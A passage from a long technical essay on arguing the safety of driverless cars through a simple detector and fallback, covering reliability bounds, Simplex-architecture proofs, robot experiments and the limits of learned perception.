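Here c1 is the worst-case harm from a missed detection and c2 the worst-case harm from a false alarm, in the same units. In the first example, missed detections occur at 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the car also makes one unnecessary emergency stop every 1,000 hours, and each does a thousandth of the harm of a missed detection, false alarms contribute 10⁻⁶ × c1 per hour, about nine times as much as missed detections. The total is still about 90 times lower than the risk without a detector. The best way to reduce it further is to make emergency stops rarer or gentler rather than to improve the detector's ability to catch faults.

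The cost c2 depends on what the alarm triggers. Littlewood and Rushby think a modest claim is enough for a fuel monitor on an Airbus A340, because a false alarm would probably just send the pilots to their troubleshooting procedures. A driverless car has no driver to consult, so its fallback acts on every alarm.

### Where the inputs come from

These theorems show how to combine the inputs and that the result is conservative if the inputs are right, but they do not provide the inputs. The main system's failure rate is the easiest input to measure. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support claimed failure rates as low as about one in 10,000 demands, if the tests match real use and someone can reliably tell whether each result was correct.

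The probability of imperfection is harder to estimate. Relevant evidence includes a very simple design, a formal specification, a mathematical proof that the code meets it, and tests without a failure. But no calculation determines whether this evidence supports a probability of 10⁻³ or only 10⁻². Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities and that they "really have little idea" what values would emerge in practice. If the final assessment finds a fault, it disproves the claim of perfection, and they say that developers must then replace the whole channel.

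The estimates may also be linked in the assessor's mind. An assessor who sees the main system fail in testing may start to doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the detector less. For two protection systems, Littlewood and Rushby combine all such doubts into one number, C, the probability that a common problem defeats both. Their example has C = 10⁻⁵, a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the complex system and a probability of imperfection of 10⁻² for the simple one. The bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from C. If both systems' probabilities fall to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound stays just above 10⁻⁵.

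British nuclear guidance recommends that no claim about common-cause faults go below 10⁻⁵, however good the supporting analysis. Littlewood and Rushby say their result could mean either that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that a single number, C, is too crude to represent every shared worry. The second may be true, but anyone who wants a smaller C still has to produce evidence for it.

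Littlewood and Povyakalo show that an assessor need not specify how the two estimates are linked. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the complex system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that the simple system's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². If both claims are true, the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most 10%, however the doubts are related, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident in the 10⁻⁷ bound. The same method of multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts applies to the product FA × PB1.

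Because of the remaining 10%, the same two statements guarantee only that the average failure probability is at most about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. The assessor has set no limit on either figure if the claims are false, so in the worst case the complex system always fails and the simple system is certainly faulty. If the assessor is also certain that the two figures cannot exceed 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the bound on the average falls to 10⁻⁵. If a safety case reports only "90% confident in 10⁻⁷", the expected number of accidents may therefore be much larger than that figure suggests.

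### Almost perfect detectors

It is difficult to show by testing that a program is perfect, because one that fails extremely rarely can also complete a long run without failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a system *quasi-perfect* if its failure probability is below some tiny value ε. For example, a reactor's protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years must handle 100 demands. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect system has about a 99% chance of handling them all, which in practice is nearly as good as perfection.

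If pB now means the probability that the simple system is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

When ε = 0, this is the original result. Allowing rare failures adds the extra term but makes evidence from testing much more useful. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, with ε = 10⁻⁶, ten million tests without a failure reduce the bound on the pair's failure probability to about 10⁻⁶, at 85% confidence. Under the stricter definition, the same tests leave the bound at 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, no better than after 100,000 tests. The benefit appears only when the number of tests is well above 1/ε. After 1,000 tests, the stricter definition gives a slightly lower bound.

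A reviewer asked Zhao and colleagues whether assessors who would not state a full probability distribution, because of the legal consequences of being wrong, would be any more willing to guess a few points on it. They replied that guessing a few points is much easier, and that an assessor who still cannot do it should refuse to speculate. That is a fair answer, but it means the method may sometimes produce no number. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) seeks stronger evidence in the operating records of similar earlier systems. That could help with a standard type of aircraft monitor, but developers of driverless cars have few comparable detectors.

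### What a caught failure proves

The worst-case assumption in step 2 causes problems when assessors try to learn from experience. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) examines what happens when an assessor builds this assumption into a statistical model and then updates the model with test results. If the complex system fails and the simple one works, the probability that the simple one is perfect becomes 100%, because the model assumes that an imperfect one would have failed too. In Popov's example, the assessor starts with a 50% belief that the simple system is perfect, and this rises to 100% after 5,000 tests in which the complex system alone fails once.

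This is absurd, and it matters for monitored vehicles because their service records should contain failures that the detector caught. With the main system in the earlier examples, the first caught failure would be likely within about 10,000 hours. The original bound still holds despite the criticism, because it doesn't use such records, and Popov confirms that the assumptions stay conservative as long as nothing fails. But an assessor who wants to learn from caught failures needs a different model. A failure of the simple system has the opposite effect. It reduces the belief that the simple system is perfect to zero, and under the same assumption the pair is then no better than the complex system alone.

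### When the detector has to interpret the world

Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that perfection can apply only to the code that checks a property, not to how well the property tracks the danger. The code that rejects any path with an obstacle inside the stopping distance may be perfect, but the sensors may miss an obstacle, or a wet road may lengthen the stopping distance. The property tracks the danger better in some situations than others, so the match between them has a reliability, like the main system. On American Airlines Flight 903, for instance, a monitor correctly flagged roll rates that its designers had thought implausible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

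We therefore have only a coverage figure for a detector that must interpret the world. Quasi-perfection does not help much, because the bound does not multiply ε by the complex system's failure probability. If the simple system fails on one demand in 1,000, the bound is about one in 1,000, even if the complex system rarely fails.

If coverage is 99.9% and the main system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the detector misses dangerous failures at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A PB1 of 10⁻³ gave the same rate before accounting for shared causes, but it described a different situation. In a fleet that drives a million hours a day, the main systems fail dangerously about 100 times a day. With 99.9% coverage, the detectors miss one of these failures every ten days on average. With a PB1 of 10⁻³, the detectors have a 999 in 1,000 chance of never missing a failure and a 1 in 1,000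 chance of having a fault that, in the worst case, makes them miss all 100 every day.

Coverage is at least measurable. If the true coverage is c, the probability that the detector catches n independent failures in a row is cⁿ. As in the test for a billion-hour failure rate, 95% confidence means that a detector exactly at the limit, here 99.9%, would pass only 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

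The detector must catch all 3,000 failures. If it misses one, the test needs about 4,700 failures in total. This detector needs 99.999% coverage to meet the billion-hour target, and demonstrating that coverage takes about 300,000 failures without a miss.

Collecting these failures on the road takes as long as testing the whole vehicle directly. At one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, collecting 3,000 takes 30 million hours of driving. A direct test for one missed failure in ten million hours takes 3/10⁻⁷ hours, which is also 30 million. The two times are always equal, because a better main system produces fewer failures with which to measure the detector. A coverage test is faster only if engineers get failures another way, such as by simulation or by deliberately introducing faults. They then have to argue that these failures resemble the ones the main system will produce in traffic and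 occur in the same proportions. If the artificial failures are easier to detect, the measured coverage will be too high.

The failures also have to be independent. Three thousand errors from 30 drives through the same fog provide much less evidence than 3,000 from separate occasions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make conclusions from failure-free tests extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure probability can be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Their method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

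When tests may be correlated, more testing does not always increase confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) compares a system that might be free of faults with one that certainly is not. Further tests without a failure never undermine confidence in the first system's reliability, but they can eventually undermine confidence in the second's, because a very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests are all alike. A detector that interprets sensor data is in the second group, since nobody can plausibly claim that it will never be wrong.

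Real test records also contain misses. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs and a record of both successes and failures. Its example treats successive trials as independent. An engineer could use the same approach for a detector that caught 2,990 of 3,000 failures, but would still have to justify choosing those 3,000.

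## What formal proofs guarantee, and what they assume

Testing can only sample a detector's coverage, but control engineers can sometimes prove that the detector and the fallback together enforce a requirement against every command the main system could issue. The requirement must be one that can be stated mathematically, such as never reaching the obstacle ahead. If the proof's assumptions hold, the detector misses no failure that would violate the requirement, so the safety argument is mostly about whether they hold.

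Many such proofs concern the Simplex architecture, which consists of an untrusted high-performance controller (the main system), a verified safe controller (the fallback), and logic that switches between them (the detector). The principle behind it is the title of a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item. They also set a time limit and check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, however the fast program works. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation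 supervised by Sha, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

It is easy to check that a list is in order, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's detector therefore rejects any command that might take the vehicle beyond what the safe controller can stabilise, and accepts all others without checking that they are correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, but it should keep the aircraft within the limits that a simpler secondary controller, which uses control laws from the older 747, can handle.

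### The recoverable region

A vehicle's *state* is the set of quantities, such as position and speed, that determine how it can move next. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. But a vehicle in an admissible state may already be unable to avoid violating a constraint later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a wall but will, because it is two feet away and moving at 100 miles per hour.

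A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the vehicle admissible from that state onward. The *recoverable region* is the set of all such states. It depends on the vehicle's surroundings and on the fallback, so a car with worn brakes has a smaller region than the same car with new ones.

The central theorem is that if the vehicle starts in the recoverable region, and the fallback takes over before the vehicle leaves it, the vehicle stays safe whatever the main system does. The proof follows one decision cycle:

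1. The vehicle is in a recoverable state, and the main system proposes a command.
2. The detector predicts the state that the command would produce by the next cycle.
3. If that state is recoverable, the detector lets the command through, and the next cycle starts from a recoverable state.
4. If it is not, the fallback takes over now, while the state is still recoverable. By definition, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe from there.

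The same reasoning applies to every later cycle. It doesn't rely on any property of the main system, so developers can retrain a neural network without redoing the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues see the method as extra protection and still want some confidence in the main system.

### Why the check must look ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s², and 0.5 seconds pass between detection and braking. The car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. Each further 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1.5 metres.

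If the detector checks ten times a second and compares only the current distance with this limit, the car can pass one check at 26.3 metres and be 24.8 metres from the obstacle at the next. The detector then raises the alarm, but the car can no longer stop in time and hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. The detector therefore has to check whether the car will still be recoverable after one decision period plus the switching delay. At constant speed, this raises the limit to 27.75 metres.

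The proof also can't assume constant speed if it is to hold for any command, because the main system might be accelerating towards the obstacle. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² during those 0.6 seconds, it could reach 16.2 m/s before it starts to brake, and the limit rises to about 31.2 metres.

Caution about the road has a larger effect. If the engineers assume only 4 m/s² of braking because the road might be wet, the original limit of 26.25 metres becomes 35.6 metres. On a dry road with 30 metres clear, the brakes could stop the car in time, but the detector would still intervene, causing a false alarm even though it is working as designed. The alternative is to drive more slowly. If the car can see only 26.25 metres ahead, the wet-road assumption lowers its permitted speed from 15 to 12.6 m/s. Doubling the delay to one second instead would lower it to 12.7 m/s, so faster hardware can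 offset some of the restriction that cautious assumptions impose.

Engineers can also reverse the calculation to find a *detection-time budget*. If the obstacle first becomes visible at 30 metres, the car has 30 − 18.75 = 11.25 metres to spare, or 0.75 seconds at 15 m/s. Sensing, deciding, switching and building up brake pressure must all fit into that time. In *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, Tabatabaeipour and Blanke similarly calculate a limit on the time taken to detect, isolate and recover from a fault. They derive it from the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to its intended operating point.

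### Three ways to set the switching rule

For a car braking in a straight line, a short formula gives the exact boundary of the recoverable region. Nobody has such a formula for most vehicles, so engineers have to choose between more computing time and more unnecessary interventions.

One option is to compute the region in advance. Exact computation soon becomes intractable as the number of state variables grows, so engineers usually use a simpler shape that fits inside the true region, such as an ellipsoid. Checking whether a state lies inside an ellipsoid takes very little computation, but the detector also rejects every recoverable state outside it, which can be a large share of the recoverable states.

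The detector can also compute reachability while the vehicle is moving. It simulates the fallback from the predicted next state and accepts the command if the simulated vehicle stays admissible and ends in a state it can safely maintain, such as a standstill or, for an aircraft, circling. This is less conservative because the check only has to cover the present situation. An unverified planner can also propose the fallback trajectories, since the vehicle can always follow the last one that passed the check. Koopman and colleagues' patent uses a similar arrangement.

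But the simulation has to finish within each decision period, and its errors grow with its length. To allow for uncertainty, the detector has to compute a tube that contains all possible trajectories, not just one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) explains that the approximations in such a tube accumulate, so it can become wide enough to trigger needless interventions. Tight calculations for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to run on board.

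A *barrier function* assigns each state a number, h, that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. The rule then limits how fast h may fall. In the braking example, ignoring delay, h = d − v²/12, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. Suppose h may fall each second by no more than its current value. The limit on the car's acceleration, u, is then

u ≤ 6 × (h/v − 1)

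At 15 m/s and 33.75 metres from the obstacle, h is 15 and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 26.25 metres, and at the full 6 m/s² at 18.75 metres. A filter built on this rule changes the main system's command only as much as the limit requires. It intervenes earlier and more gently than a switch that acts only at the last moment.

The filter usually has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle, which takes more computation than checking an ellipsoid. How conservative the filter is depends on its barrier function, and Jäger and colleagues describe finding a valid one for a nonlinear system with limited controls as an open problem. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters eliminate *chatter*, the rapid switching that wears out actuators, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter near the boundary as one of the filters'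 main drawbacks. Sensor noise may explain the difference, since a filter can be smooth in a model without noise and still react to small fluctuations in real measurements.

A barrier function can also trigger an ordinary switch. Mehmood and colleagues calculate the most that h could fall in one period under the worst possible command, and their switch hands over to the fallback once h is smaller than that. The check takes little computation, but it assumes that every command is the worst possible one.

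All three methods also need a rule for returning control to the main system. If it gets control back as soon as the vehicle re-enters the region, the vehicle may immediately leave again. Mehmood and colleagues wait until h is large enough to rule out another alarm for several periods. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a *dwell time*, a period under the safe controller long enough for the system to stabilise.

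### Neural controllers on a pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two machines with Simplex built around neural networks. Each machine used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer between isolated operating systems, to keep the network apart from the detector and fallback.

The first machine balanced a pole on a rotating arm. A network with 128 hidden neurons controlled it, a simple linear controller served as the fallback, and the detector used an ellipsoid computed in advance. After the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability. The detector switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole before the network took over again. Computing the position within the ellipsoid took less than half a microsecond.

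Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the omission caused no trouble in their experiments. They also checked the ellipsoid by sampling its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found that the fallback could recover from every state they sampled. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they provide good experimental evidence for the pendulum, not a proof.

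The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about two metres wide. Its detector used only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The detector capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three zones near obstacles and at 1 m/s in the middle one, and stopped the rover in the closest. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the detector triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the detector slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover completed the course without an emergency stop.

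However, the researchers had made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in such a narrow corridor. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, a limit that the simulated attack removed. The rover got through, but its protection at the sides had depended on the network staying within that limit, even though the design treats the network as untrustworthy.

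### Regions that adapt to the path

Jäger and colleagues wanted a larger recoverable region without computing reachability on board. Their vehicle was a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They computed in advance, for each of several ranges of path curvature, the states from which a simple path-following controller could recover. While driving, the robot estimated the curvature ahead and used only the regions for the relevant ranges. On a gentle bend, it therefore did not have to allow for the sharpest bend in the specification. The offline calculation took about 100 minutes for each fallback configuration.

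The method was tested in simulation by reversing the main system's steering for three seconds. When the simulation used the same equations as the proof, a one-step prediction was enough, and the largest deviation from the path across four sets of 1,000 runs was 0.982 metres. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed as far as 3.3 metres with the one-step prediction. The real robot strayed more than 11 metres in one configuration.

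The real robot needed a longer prediction to stay safe. Ten steps, or half a second, kept it within a metre when it had one fallback configuration, but not always when it could switch between two. Only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, worked in every configuration, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. The real robot did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so these results do not contradict the theorem. But the 15 steps are a safety margin found by trial and error and are not part of the proof. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and actuator delay in the offline calculation, which might make the tuning unnecessary.

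The check took little of each 50-millisecond period, averaging 0.028 milliseconds over 81,749 decisions and reaching 4.13 milliseconds at most. A neural network trained on human driving also served as the main system, with a 12-step prediction. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run.

Adapting to the path also adds a source of error, because the robot estimates curvature from a series of waypoints. A long series smooths out noise but can make the robot underestimate a sharp bend, and the detector then uses a region that is too large. A short series follows bends more closely but reacts to noise and causes false alarms. The researchers chose the long series for the real robot.

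### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still drive into a restricted area or run out of fuel. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested designs that put a separate monitor at each level of control, from keeping an aircraft stable up to assigning its tasks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests a monitor of high-level commands in a simple driving simulator. Each mission has checkpoints, a destination, restricted areas and a fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission.

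The experiment introduced faulty mission commands in 108 runs for each method. The car completed 44% of its missions both without a monitor and with a conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. The mission-level monitor raised the completion rate to 73% and cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31% to 15%. The conventional monitor failed because of a requirements gap, since it could not detect violations of requirements that had not been specified for it.

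Prediction length mattered here too. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, it intervened about 17 times per run and only 52% of missions succeeded, because it often reacted after the mission had become infeasible. When it predicted four steps ahead, it intervened about five times per run and 72% succeeded. In runs without faults, the four-step version rejected 8% of feasible commands.

The monitor predicts the effect of the main system's command but does not check whether the fallback could recover from the resulting state, so the Simplex theorem does not apply. In all 30 of the monitor's failed runs, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, and 24 of those runs included a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback could only follow its lane and slow down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. A better fallback was the greater need, though a better detector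 would have helped in some cases, since detection was late or absent in nine of the runs.

### The premises of the proofs

Every proof of this kind relies on four premises:

1. The model of the vehicle's dynamics is correct, or its stated error bounds contain the real behaviour.
2. The detector knows the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings.
3. The fallback works as the model assumes, from every state in which it might take over.
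4. The hardware keeps the detector and fallback separate from the main system, and runs them correctly and on time.

Jäger and colleagues' robot shows how much the first premise matters. Engineers can relax it by proving safety for a range of possible behaviour, such as braking rates between 4 and 8 m/s². This makes the proof more robust but the recoverable region smaller, as in the wet-road example. The model should also include other road users. Mehmood and colleagues prove that a whole group of robots stays safe if each one runs their architecture and takes half the responsibility for avoiding each neighbour. This is a reasonable assumption for robots from one designer, but human drivers have not agreed to share responsibility in this way.

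The second premise is especially hard to satisfy for a car, which has to infer most of its surroundings from cameras and other sensors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles that use large general-purpose AI models. It warns that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the world model that the formal checks rely on.

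For the fourth premise, Sha requires that the simple component be protected from faults in the complex software, run within the time limits, and work correctly despite any fault in a stated list. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) makes the timing requirement explicit by stating that the guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle. A hypervisor can provide much of the separation in software, but it does not protect against the loss of a shared power supply.

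If its premises hold, a proof establishes two of the six conditions for a safety case that rests on a detector: the detector raises the alarm in time (the second condition), and a safe fallback exists wherever an alarm may occur (the fifth). It also establishes part of the first condition, since no command can take the vehicle out of the recoverable region undetected. But the proof covers only the requirements written into the model. For example, a proof that a car will never hit an obstacle does not cover a flooded dip that the model treats as road.

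Engineers can also verify the detector's code, which supports the third condition, but they still have to find faults that develop later in its hardware. The proof assumes the fourth condition, because it relies on the state estimate being true, and a blinded sensor that misleads both the main system and the detector makes that estimate false.

The theorem does not cover the sixth condition, that false alarms are tolerable. A detector that never lets the car leave its parking space would satisfy the proof, so designers have to decide separately how much intervention people will accept. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system rank doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the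 results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

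## Where the detector gets its picture of the world

The proofs assume that the detector receives accurate information about its surroundings, but on a public road that information usually comes from machine learning. The main objection from design analysis to basing a safety case on a detector is that engineers can verify the check, but the information it uses may be wrong.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the world model into two parts. The *local model* records what is around the vehicle now, such as the road layout, signs and other road users. The *domain model* describes how those things behave, for example how hard a car can brake. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and verify it by ordinary means. The local model comes from perception software, which developers build with machine learning because nobody can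 write an exact rule for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) notes that without such a rule there is no specification to verify a network against, and that the proof tools of the time could not handle networks as large as those used for perception.

### Assured and unassured detectors

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if highly assured detectors can check and enforce its safety without using machine learning to perceive or act. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that a learned system flies inside a *geofence*, a permitted block of airspace. The detector gets the aircraft's position from a conventional navigation system and compares it with the boundary. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. The learned software cannot affect the check. If the detector is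 simple enough to be possibly perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, the safety claim for the whole aircraft can be very strong.

A self-driving car is usually *unassuredly guarded* because its detector gets the positions of pedestrians from a neural network, even if it applies the laws of motion flawlessly to every planned path. The classification depends as much on the hazard as on the vehicle. An assuredly guarded aircraft would probably lose that status if it also had to avoid balloons that only a camera and a neural network could find.

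### What the detector sees

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs by asking whether engineers could justify a guarantee about each one, which is a stricter test than whether it usually works.

In the simplest guarded design, the detector reads the same local model as the main system. Several published checks on driving work this way, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, and REDriver, which compares planned trajectories with Chinese traffic law. They can catch a plan to cut in too closely, but they can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the shared model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers may be able to verify such a detector's code but cannot assure the detector or the car.

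Engineers can instead give the detector its own learned perception, with different software, training data or sensors. The detector can also have an easier task. The main system has to determine whether an object is a cyclist and where the cyclist is looking, while the detector can draw a generous box around any solid object. This should prevent some accidents, but Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the design unassurable. As with other pairs of diverse systems, nobody can show that the two networks fail independently, and developers keep finding difficult scenes they haven't covered. The two models will also sometimes produce conflicting results, which can cause false alarms.

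Fusing several perception systems into one local model removes the disagreement between them, and Bloomfield and Rushby rate the result "weakly assurable". On their rough scale, weak assurance supports a failure rate of about one in 1,000, modest assurance one in a million and strong assurance one in a billion. Fusion can also add errors. In the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, the fused classification of the victim kept changing, so the software never worked out her path.

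They prefer a fusion method that starts from the model. The software predicts what the sensors should show next, then corrects the model to reduce the error. A large error also serves as a warning. For instance, if a car ahead vanishes, the system can infer that an undetected lorry is hiding it and drive more cautiously. They expect even this method to justify only modest confidence.

For strong assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby require a backup that perceives the world without machine learning. In a car, this might be a radar and a conventional program that brakes hard for anything close ahead. They consider designs with such a backup assurable, with or without a learned detector, because errors in the learned local model cannot affect the backup.

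That verdict covers only the hazards the backup can recognise, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the backup's coverage in a car needs careful justification. Frontal collisions are only one kind of accident, and a study they cite sorted 5.9 million American crashes into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions.

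### How much credit the learned parts deserve

These verdicts reflect what Bloomfield and Rushby call the *dependability* perspective. In its pure form, engineers take no credit for the learned parts, so the safety case has to hold however badly those parts behave. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way. Under the *trustworthiness* perspective, they seek assurance of the learned parts themselves, through careful training, testing and restrictions on what those parts can do. Most real designs fall between the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby think both perspectives have merit when applied well.

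The case for trustworthy perception is partly practical, because good perception can detect a hazard earlier than a simple radar system, letting the vehicle change lanes instead of making an emergency stop. A detector may also need AI to perceive, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, although they urge engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". The safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) likewise include one for a monitored system and a separate one for a learned sensor, which draws on real and simulated trials and on how developers built the sensor.

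Learned sensors are hard to assure. Researchers can prove that slight changes to an input will not change the output of a relatively simple network, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that these proofs have not scaled to a car's object detector. They also think the proofs address the wrong property, because accuracy is what matters and a network can be consistently wrong. Training data is another weakness, because developers need so much of it that they often have another AI system label it.

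How much credit the learned parts deserve also depends on the safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the current toll, would be a disaster. Road experience justifies little credit for the learned parts when the target is that strict. A record like Waymo's justifies some if the target is looser, but only for the conditions in which the cars drove. Jackson and colleagues also point out that any change to the code undermines the statistics.

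### Crude or unassurable

Engineers therefore seem to have to choose between assuring a crude detector and using a capable one without assurance. Jackson and colleagues describe this trade-off with three properties that a conventional detector for a driverless car is unlikely to combine. The detector should be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (intervening only when necessary) and *sensitive* (protecting the car across a wide range of typical conditions). Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a crash, so it is not sensitive enough. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be tolerant and sensitive, but it depends on perception that nobody can verify.

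Snowflakes reflect a lidar's laser, which makes it hard for a simple detector to tell snow from an obstacle. A detector that brakes only when at least a tenth of the returns come from within the stopping distance will miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. With a much lower threshold, it will brake for snow. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles avoids both errors but is harder to verify.

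Bloomfield and Rushby would make a crude detector more acceptable by adding layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it runs, and an assured shutdown system. In a car, a learned safety detector could serve as the limitation system. Suppose the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup cannot identify boxes and would brake hard. The limitation system cannot identify the box either, but detects it early enough for the car to change lanes.

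If the main system would trigger the backup once every 100 hours and the middle layer prevents 99% of those cases, emergency stops fall to one every 10,000 hours. The middle layer does not need strong assurance, because safety still depends on the backup. But layering does not widen the range of hazards the backup detects. Engineers also have to design the layers together, because the main system must avoid even safe manoeuvres that would trigger the backup.

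Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the ODD into *micro-ODDs*, each with its own assured backup. Forward radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a motorway, the backup could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and adjust the car's speed. Another detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the backup. This detector would need assurance too, because a mistake would leave the car with the wrong protection. They think its task may be simple enough to do without AI, but they report no test of the idea.

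The remaining reply is to change the system's task to one that does not need sophisticated perception. An autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track, for example, does not share its route with pedestrians or other vehicles. This is the most convincing of the three replies for safety, but it rules out driving on public roads.

### Evidence that a simple program can check

Jackson and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma with *certified control*, which uses complex perception without trusting its conclusions. For each action it proposes, the main system must give the detector a *certificate* containing the action, sensor readings that support it and, where necessary, an interpretation of those readings. The detector checks the certificate instead of searching for obstacles itself, and blocks the action if the check fails. The main system chooses which readings to include, but it cannot invent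 any because the sensor signs them cryptographically.

Their main example lets a car continue ahead in snow. A lidar return from 40 metres away is direct physical evidence that nothing solid blocked the beam over that distance. The main system labels points with few close neighbours as snow, discards them, and arranges the rest in horizontal rows. The detector then checks three things:

1. Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
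2. The points span a rectangle across the lane, from side to side and from top to bottom.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points and between rows stay within set limits.

Suppose the limits allow gaps of 10 centimetres horizontally and 30 vertically. Any obstacle in the lane that is wider and taller than this, and closer than the stopping distance, would block at least one beam, which would return from too close and fail the distance check. If the certificate passes, there is no such obstacle in the rectangle. The main system also cannot hide such an obstacle by leaving out its points, because that would leave a gap larger than the limits allow.

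The detector has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the checks, and confirmed the central geometric step with an automatic theorem prover for up to 100 points. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. The detector accepted certificates when the path behind the confetti was clear. It rejected the certificate when they altered the main system to also filter out thin obstacles, using plastic cables to simulate fallen branches. These demonstrations did not provide error rates, so they don't measure coverage.

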